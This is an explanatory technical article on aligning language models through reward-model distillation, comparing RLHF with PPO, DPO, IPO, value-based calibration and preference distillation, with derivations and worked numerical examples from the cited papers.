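# Reward-model distillation: aligning language models with supervised losses instead of reinforcement learning

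## Preferences, reward models and the objective of RLHF

Reward-model distillation trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI used for the original ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers collect human comparisons between responses, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Distillation replaces the reinforcement learning step with an ordinary supervised loss that uses the reward model's scores as targets.

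Researchers at OpenAI developed the RLHF recipe over about three years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to short continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to produce summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone or the quality of a summary.

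### The language model as a policy

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chaining these predictions gives a probability for a whole response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Logarithms make very small probabilities easier to work with. If each token in a 30-token summary had probability one half, the summary would have a probability of about one in a billion and a log-probability of about −20.8.

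In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model and an action is a whole response. Lambert points out that this simplifies the usual setting in three ways: the prompt comes from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the whole response receives a single score.

Supervised training uses data collected beforehand. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the model's outputs on those data are from their targets. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The simplest example is fine-tuning on human-written responses $y$ to prompts $x$, with the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF uses the resulting model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Alignment starts from this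 model, and the policy has to stay close to it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the training responses, so changing the weights also changes the data. Sampling picks discrete tokens, so the score can't be differentiated directly with respect to the weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this non-differentiability as the reason developers usually use reinforcement learning to optimize the RLHF objective.

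### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers could not do it consistently, and asked them instead to pick the best of several responses. Even comparisons are noisy: the labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a score $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

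$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its argument, the difference between the two scores, is the reward margin. When the margin is zero, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reconstruction of OpenAI's summarisation work, shows several summaries of one Reddit post with their scores from a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters. A summary from a policy trained by RLHF scored 2.87, and one from a policy trained by a rival method, DPO, scored 1.35. The margin is 1.52, so the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the first summary with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.52})$, or about 82%. The human-written summary of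 the same post scored −1.66, which is 4.53 below the RLHF summary, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer the RLHF summary to the human-written one is about 99%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

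In the example with a margin of 1.52, the comparison adds about 0.20 to the loss if the labeller preferred the first summary and 1.72 if they preferred the second.

This loss depends only on the differences between responses' scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

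The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, changed to output one number instead of next-token probabilities. It keeps the layers that turn text into an internal vector (the backbone) and uses a new small head, often a single linear layer, to turn that vector into the number. The compute needed to train the reward model depends mostly on how much of this network is trained.

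The resulting reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. On held-out comparisons, the reward models of Huang and colleagues picked the human choice 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. Accuracy rose with the margin, as it should, but did not follow the logistic curve closely, so the 99% above deserves some suspicion. The practical reason for accepting a rough model, according to the textbook account in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that it saves money by reducing the need for human input. In their reconstruction, Huang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 93,000 comparisons and then used it to score a million responses.

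### The objective

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

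$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence is an average over responses drawn from the first. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.37 in the order RLHF uses and 0.51 in the reverse order.

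The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the distance penalty relative to the score. Suppose the first of those two responses scores 1 and the second 0. Moving from even odds to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average score by 0.4 and adds a penalty of $0.37\beta$. This move lowers the objective at $\beta = 2$ and raises it slightly at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the reconstruction by Huang and colleagues, the penalty in this small example is only about 0.02. It becomes large only when the policy has moved a long way over many tokens.

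According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep responses near those on which the reward model was accurate. It can fail at the second purpose. In two of the runs that Huang and colleagues made with 1-billion-parameter models, the divergence climbed to about 50 in one and 85 in the other. The penalized objective ended higher than in the other runs, yet a GPT judge preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the models' summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

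### One step of PPO

Classic RLHF usually maximises this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it samples some actions, then raises the probability of those that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. For a language model, each step begins with the current policy generating a response to every prompt in a batch (512 prompts in the reconstruction).

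The reward model then gives each complete response one score, which the training code assigns to the final token. Every token's reward also includes a KL penalty term, $-\beta \log\big[\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$. These rewards sum to $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the response, and the average of this sum over samples is the objective above.

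One number for a whole response is weak guidance about which tokens deserve credit. A further network, the value network, therefore predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Writing $V_t$ for that prediction and $R_t$ for the reward at token $t$, the surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is a sum of this and later surprises, with later ones counting for less. A positive advantage means that the response went better from that token on than the value network predicted.

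Last comes the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the weights now in training divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For a token with positive advantage, raising the probability improves this quantity only until it reaches 1.2 times the original value. Beyond that the gradient is zero. The clipping makes it safe to reuse a batch for several updates (four in the reconstruction) before discarding it and sampling afresh. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping, and the same algorithm with neither clipping nor a KL penalty averaged −0.39.

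This training requires four networks. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, lists them as the policy, the reference model, the value network (or critic) and the reward model. Training updates only the policy and the value network. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and the value network usually starts as a copy of the reward model. In a test with 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 12 eight-GPU machines, one step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds to generate responses.

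### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shortcut. Define a response's implicit reward as $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which is positive when the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does. Put this in place of the score in the reward-model loss, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

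$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

DPO removes the separate reward model, the value network and the sampling of responses during training. It needs only a policy, a frozen reference model and a fixed set of human comparisons.

DPO's simplicity has made it popular, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that its loss also admits degenerate solutions.

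### The TL;DR task

Many of the experiments that compare these methods use the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. In a typical short post, a 20-year-old who is cycling to the beach the next day for his first ever date asks what to bring. Stiennon and colleagues also released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries.

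The usual measure is the win rate, the share of posts on which a judge prefers the policy's summary to the one the post's author wrote. With human judges, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained by RLHF reached 61%, while a supervised model ten times its size reached 43%. Part of such gains comes from the RLHF policies writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points.

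Later experiments mostly replace the human judges with GPT-4. Rafailov and colleagues tested this substitution on summaries from DPO and PPO and found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4's judgments depended on the wording of the prompt, and a simpler prompt led it to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

Win rates can be compared only within a paper. Rafailov and colleagues started from the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper with experiments on the same task, started from the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and found the opposite order, with RLHF at 72% and DPO at 47%.

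### Between RLHF and DPO

Reward distillation sits between these two methods. Like RLHF it trains an explicit reward model, and like DPO it trains the policy by gradient descent on a supervised loss, with no policy-gradient step and no value network. In the version of Fisch and colleagues, the reward model scores a fixed collection of responses once, before the policy's training begins, and the policy then learns to make differences in its implicit reward match the reward margins. (Developers also use "distillation" for training one language model to imitate another. Here the teacher produces scores, not text.)

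The targets contain more information than DPO's human labels, which record only which summary won. In the Reddit example above, the label would be the same whether the RLHF summary beat the DPO summary or the human-written one. The reward margins for those two pairs are 1.52 and 4.53, so a policy trained on margins has to separate the second pair about three times as far. Whether this extra information helps depends on whether the margins are accurate.

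*Beyond RLHF* claims that the arrangement avoids reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are typically slow to converge, and that the additional reward model adds little overhead, because a shallow network on top of a frozen language model is usually enough.

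## Matching the policy's log-probabilities to reward differences

Reward distillation takes its targets from an exact formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. This formula contains a sum over more responses than any computer could list. The sum is the same for every response to a given prompt, so comparing two responses cancels it and leaves a target for supervised training.

### The best policy for a given reward

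Consider a single prompt, and suppose that the policy could be any probability distribution over responses. The distribution that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The numerator is the response's probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when $\beta$ is small and stays near the reference model when $\beta$ is large. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues.

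Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

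The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

As an example, take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Reference probability × exp(score) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
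|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.776$, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy has an average score of 1.534 and a KL penalty of 0.205, so its objective is 1.329. The reference model has no penalty, and its objective is 1.1. A policy that always answered B would have the highest possible average score, 2, but its penalty of 1.204 would reduce its objective to 0.796, below the reference model's.

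$Z$ is quick to compute when there are only three possible responses. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{141}$ responses of 30 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them.

### Cancelling the sum

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right, $\hat r^*(x,y)$ for short, is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The second is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. Writing the equation for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt and subtracting removes it:

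$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \hat r^*(x,y_1) - \hat r^*(x,y_2).$$

The last column of the table confirms this. B's entry is 1.000 above A's and 2.000 above C's, and A's is 1.000 above C's. These differences equal the reward margins.

DPO starts from the same equation, and *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two methods differ. DPO's derivation substitutes the equation's right-hand side for the reward in the reward-model loss, which eliminates both $Z(x)$ and $r$ and leaves only the human labels. Matching reward differences only requires subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another, which eliminates $Z(x)$ but keeps the reward.

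Reward distillation trains the policy to satisfy the subtracted equation. With $\hat r$ for the policy's implicit reward, the loss that Fisch and colleagues analyse is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2)}\Big[\big(\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - [\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)]\,\big)^2\Big].$$

The pairs need no human labels, and swapping the two responses in a pair doesn't change the loss because the error is squared. The loss is easy to compute from two reward-model scores and two log-probabilities each from the policy and the reference model.

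Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. In the three-response example, the loss is then 4 for the pair B and C, and 1 for each of the other pairs. A gradient step on B and C raises B's log-probability relative to C's, in proportion to the remaining error. If the implicit margin exceeds 2, the gradient changes sign and further steps on the pair reduce it.

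The value of $\beta$ determines how far the probabilities have to move. One Reddit post in the previous section had two summaries with a reward margin of 1.52. At $\beta = 0.05$, the difference between their log-ratios has to reach $1.52/0.05 = 30.4$, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 16 trillion. This change accumulates over many tokens. If each summary had 30 tokens and the two summaries shared the change equally, the average token's log-probability would move by about 0.5.

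### When the minimiser is the RLHF optimum

Fisch and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any policy that minimises the distillation loss over all possible policies also maximises the RLHF objective, for any positive $\beta$. The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, that every pair of responses to every prompt has some chance of appearing in the training data, and that the reward is deterministic and finite.

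The optimal policy satisfies the subtracted equation exactly, so its loss is zero. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so its log-probabilities differ from the optimal policy's by the same constant for every response. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the constant is zero.

The argument does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so the scores can come from any source. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, since it is used only during training.

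No real dataset includes every response, and the theorem fails without that condition. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data, and show that infinitely many policies then minimise the loss. The same thing happens in the example above if all the training pairs compare A with B. The loss is then zero whenever B is 1.63 times as probable as A. A policy with probabilities of 0.010, 0.016 and 0.974 for A, B and C therefore has zero loss, but it nearly always gives the worst response, and its average score is 0.04, against 1.1 for the reference model. Adding pairs that compare B with C would be enough to rule this policy out, because the margin between A and C follows from the other two. A language model's training data includes only a handful of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, and the policy's behaviour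 on the rest depends on how the network generalises.

Taking the minimum over all possible policies is also an idealisation, because a language model has a fixed architecture and a finite number of weights. *Beyond RLHF* calls the assumption unrealistic. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO when no available policy can represent the true reward. The trained policy then depends on how often each pair appears in the data. It can reverse preferences and can have a lower average reward than the reference model.

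Squared-error distillation has the same weakness. Suppose the policy in the three-response example can raise or lower A's log-probability relative to B and C, but cannot change the odds between B and C. Fitting only the pair A and B would lower A by 1, and fitting only the pair A and C would raise it by 1. Least squares takes the average of the two, weighted by how often each pair appears. If 90% of the pairs compare A with C and the rest compare A with B, the fit raises A by 0.8. This makes A more likely relative to B, although B scores higher, and the average score falls from 1.10 to 1.06. With the frequencies swapped, the average score rises to 1.14. Maximising the RLHF objective with the same reward could never lower the average score, because keeping the reference model is always an option and incurs no penalty.

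The condition that rewards be finite is the easiest to meet, because a reward model outputs a finite number for every response. This condition also distinguishes distillation from DPO.

### How labels alone can fail

Suppose one labeller prefers response B to response A. DPO's loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin of B over A. The loss falls as $m$ grows and approaches zero only as $m$ goes to infinity, so no finite margin minimizes it.

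People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of labels can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would choose B, three labellers will all choose B about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that fitting an apparently certain preference requires an infinite reward difference, which drives the rejected response's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

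Fisch and colleagues turn this into a general result about DPO. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, their Proposition 1 shows that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is infinite at any minimum of the DPO loss. The coefficient $\beta$ can slow the approach to this limit but cannot change it. The assumptions are simplistic, but they argue that practice is similar, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and the policy has billions of parameters.

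The paper's Corollary 1 shows that at the minimum of DPO's loss, every losing response has probability zero, but each winning response only needs a probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to responses that never appeared in the data. For example, at $\beta = 1$, a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for A, B and C has a DPO loss of 0.033 on the comparison that B won. A policy with probabilities of $10^{-12}$, 0.001 and 0.999 has a lower loss, about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, even though it gives the winning response only once in a thousand tries and otherwise gives C, which no labeller has seen.

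The loss allows such a policy, but gradient descent may not reach it. Fisch and colleagues therefore also follow the training steps in a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose "short clear summary" is preferred to "short vague summary", and the vocabulary consists of these four words, all equally likely at first. The two responses differ only in "clear" and "vague", so DPO raises the weight of "clear" and lowers the weight of "vague" by the same amount. "Short" and "summary" lose probability as "clear" gains it. The probability of the preferred response therefore rises from 1.6% to about 2%, then falls to 0.2% by the time each weight has moved by 3. At that point, "clear clear clear" has a probability of 75%.

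With a finite reward margin, the distillation loss reaches zero after a finite change in the weights. If the margin in this example is 1 and $\beta = 1$, this happens when the weights have moved by 0.5. The winner's probability is then 2.1%, higher than at the start. But if the margin is large relative to $\beta$, the winner's probability can still fall. With a margin of 1.52 and $\beta = 0.05$, the weights would have to move by 15.2, and the winner's probability would drop below one in a trillion.

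Proposition 6 of Fisch and colleagues gives the target for a single pair. For any given probability of the winner, the loss is lowest when

$$\pi(y_l \mid x) = \pi(y_w \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\,e^{-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]/\beta},$$

as long as the two probabilities do not add up to more than one. The loser keeps a definite share instead of vanishing. But the equation fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it does not stop both from falling together. This is the same gap that let C take 97% of the probability when all the pairs compared A with B. Distillation removes DPO's infinite targets, and it still needs data that cover the responses the policy might give.

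The finite margins also depend on how developers train the reward model. Its usual loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, so its margins would also grow towards infinity if it fitted every label perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, reward models underfit such data and that regularisation has been an important part of training them. They suggest this underfitting is why RLHF may be more robust than DPO. A separate reward model lets developers limit the fit and test it on held-out comparisons before training the policy.

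Distillation gains little over DPO in practice when no bias is added to the preference data. Fisch and colleagues trained policies on Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogues and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The distilled policy beat the supervised starting model in 65.6% of comparisons, and the DPO policy did so in 64.2%. When the two policies were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation had a clear advantage only in their experiments with biased preference data.

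### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different way to avoid infinite targets, without a reward model. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. A probability cannot exceed one, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. Writing $h$ for the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, the resulting loss for each labelled pair is proportional to

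$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Fisch and colleagues note that IPO is reward distillation with a very crude reward, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The reward margin is then always 1, so the distillation loss becomes $(1 - \beta h)^2 = \beta^2 (h - 1/\beta)^2$, which has the same minimum as the IPO loss when $\beta = 2\tau$.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and the preference for one of them is unanimous, DPO gives the preferred response probability 1 at any $\tau$, whereas IPO gives it 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$. Developers using IPO can therefore control how far the policy moves by setting $\tau$.

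IPO sets the same target for a narrow win as for an overwhelming one, and its targets can contradict one another. Suppose labellers prefer B to A and C to B, and the target gap between log-ratios is 1 for each pair. The policy can meet both targets by placing C two units above A. If a labeller then prefers C to A, IPO sets a target of 1 for that pair too, and the best compromise shrinks the gap between C and A from 2 to 1.33. As Fisch and colleagues point out, the additional evidence for C should widen the gap instead. Margins from a reward model don't have this problem because each response has a single score, so the margin between C and A always equals the sum of the other two.

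Matching a margin does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives this for IPO, whose target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the preferred one, a margin of 1 at $\beta = 1$ improves the preferred response's odds by a factor of 2.7, so the rejected response is still 3.7 times as likely. This also holds for distillation from a reward model and for the RLHF optimum, because the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's probabilities close to the reference model's.

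### Value-based calibration and related methods

Several groups arrived at the squared loss independently in 2024. Fisch and colleagues credit Mao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. Mao and colleagues presented their version at the EMNLP conference as value-based calibration. Gao and colleagues' REBEL algorithm applies the same regression repeatedly, each time measuring changes from the latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) group these methods as "reward distillation" in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

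Mao and colleagues designed value-based calibration to handle near-ties. If two responses have almost the same score and a third scores far higher, a method that uses only the ranking may place the middle response closer to the best one than to its near-equal. Value-based calibration makes the gaps in log-ratio proportional to the gaps in score. It also divides each reward margin by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the three-response example, the standard deviation is 0.82, so a margin of 1 becomes 1.22. Mao and colleagues derive this version from an RLHF objective with a heavier KL penalty on prompts where scores vary more, and they expect it to stabilise training.

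The normalisation can magnify small differences in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives three responses scored 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 the same targets as responses scored 1, 2 and 0. The policy would then learn to separate responses that the reward model scores almost equally, and the difference may be noise.

Mao and colleagues generated 8 or 16 responses to each prompt from the supervised model, scored them once and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on all the pairs. Their DPO baseline used the same procedure, except that it converted the scores into rankings. The comparison is therefore unusually direct, although some of the gain may come from the normalisation rather than the scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 20.9 percentage points on TL;DR and by 6.5 points on Anthropic's dialogues. In a small test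 with two human judges, value-based calibration won 45.5% of the TL;DR comparisons, lost 28.5% and tied the rest.

Mao and colleagues attribute the larger gain on TL;DR to a better reward model, which picked the human choice 73.3% of the time on TL;DR and 67.8% on the dialogues. Two datasets are too few to establish this, but a method that relies on the size of the scores as well as their order should gain more from a better reward model.

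Besides subtraction, normalizing rewards within a set of candidates also removes $Z(x)$. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which applies the same identity to image generators, also describes a version that compares a small set of candidates at once. It converts their rewards into probabilities that sum to one, does the same with the model's implicit rewards, and trains the second distribution to match the first. $Z(x)$ cancels because it multiplies every candidate's term by the same factor.

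### How this differs from knowledge distillation

In ordinary knowledge distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher's output probabilities. For language models, the teacher might supply a probability for every possible next token, or developers might fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. Either way, the student learns from a model that can do the task itself.

A reward model only scores finished text, so the policy has to start from a reference model that already writes reasonably well. Together, the reward model and the reference model define the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which serves as a kind of teacher. It is impractical to sample from $\pi^*$ or compute its probability for a single response, but the ratio of its probabilities for any two responses is easy to calculate. Reward distillation trains the policy to match those ratios.

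*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation of a teacher with a learned reward. The teacher, a large model, answers each question several times, and its most common final answer serves as the label if it is common enough. The smaller student first learns from the teacher's responses that reach this answer. Zhang and colleagues then train a reward model to score correct responses above incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct responses above the student's. They too call this reward distillation, but their method transfers the teacher's judgement of answers, and the student then learns from the reward model through PPO.

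## Which loss should carry the reward signal

Squared error is one way to measure how far the policy's margin is from the reward margin. Any loss that is lowest when the two are equal has the same solution, as long as the policy can match every margin at once. In practice it can't, and training usually stops before it has matched even the margins it could, so the choice of loss determines which errors shrink first and which remain.

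The main objection to squared error comes from *Beyond RLHF*, which Yun, Kim and colleagues first titled *Alignment as Distribution Learning*. They see no statistical reason to prefer squared error over alternatives such as absolute error. Squared error would be the maximum-likelihood choice if every reward margin were the correct value plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. But reward models learn from choices between two responses, which carry much less information about large margins than about small ones. Raising a margin from 0 to 2 changes the predicted preference from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 8 to 10 changes the prediction only from 99.97% to 99.995%. Labellers who agree with one another 73% of the time could hardly reveal the second difference.

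### Preference odds as powers of probability

Yun and colleagues start from an ideal language model $\pi^*$ that alignment is trying to recover, and assume that people's preferences reveal its probabilities:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^\gamma + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)^\gamma}.$$

The odds that people prefer one response to another equal the ratio of the responses' probabilities under the target model, raised to the power $\gamma$. In practice $\gamma$ is set between 0 and 1. If the target model makes $y_1$ a thousand times as likely as $y_2$, people prefer $y_1$ 99.9% of the time at $\gamma = 1$ and 67% of the time at $\gamma = 0.1$.

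This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is $\gamma \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting a reward model $r$ to comparisons therefore also yields an estimate of the target model, $\tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$. Generating text from $\tilde\pi$ would require the same intractable sum over responses as before, but predicting a preference between two responses requires only their scores. The trained reward model can therefore label any pair of responses, though it can't generate them, and Yun and colleagues call it a preference simulator.

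This target does not depend on the reference model. In the previous section's example, responses A, B and C had scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the RLHF optimum gave them probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With $\gamma = 1$, the new target gives them 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. A's probability falls because the high probability the reference model gave it no longer affects the target.

*Beyond RLHF* presents this as a fix for the RLHF objective. More data should normally reduce the need for regularisation, but lowering $\beta$ to zero produces a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. Keeping $\beta$ fixed ties the policy to the reference model no matter how many comparisons are available. Under the power assumption, the target remains a full distribution, and the paper proves that its methods approach that target as the number of comparisons grows.

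The assumption implies that people tend to prefer shorter summaries, but the human judges in the original summarisation experiments tended to prefer longer ones. Suppose two summaries have 25 and 50 tokens and the target model gives each token a probability of one half. The shorter summary is then $2^{25}$ times as likely, so at $\gamma = 0.1$ people should prefer it 85% of the time, whatever the summaries contain. DPO and squared-error distillation largely avoid this problem by dividing by the reference model's probability, which also falls with length.

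### A loss built from simulated labels

If human labels were the only data, the natural loss under this assumption would be $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = \gamma \log[\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x)]$ is the policy's margin for the winner over the loser. It is DPO's loss without the reference model. With a reward model, the labels can come from the simulator instead. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, the simulator picks $y_1$ with probability

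$$q = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

while the policy's own prediction is $p = \sigma(m)$, with $m$ now the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$.

Drawing random labels would add noise to training for no benefit, since the average over all possible labels has a simple form, $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Subtracting the part that does not depend on the policy leaves the KL divergence between two coin flips:

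$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The full preference-distillation loss averages this over the training pairs and adds the familiar penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model enters only through the penalty.

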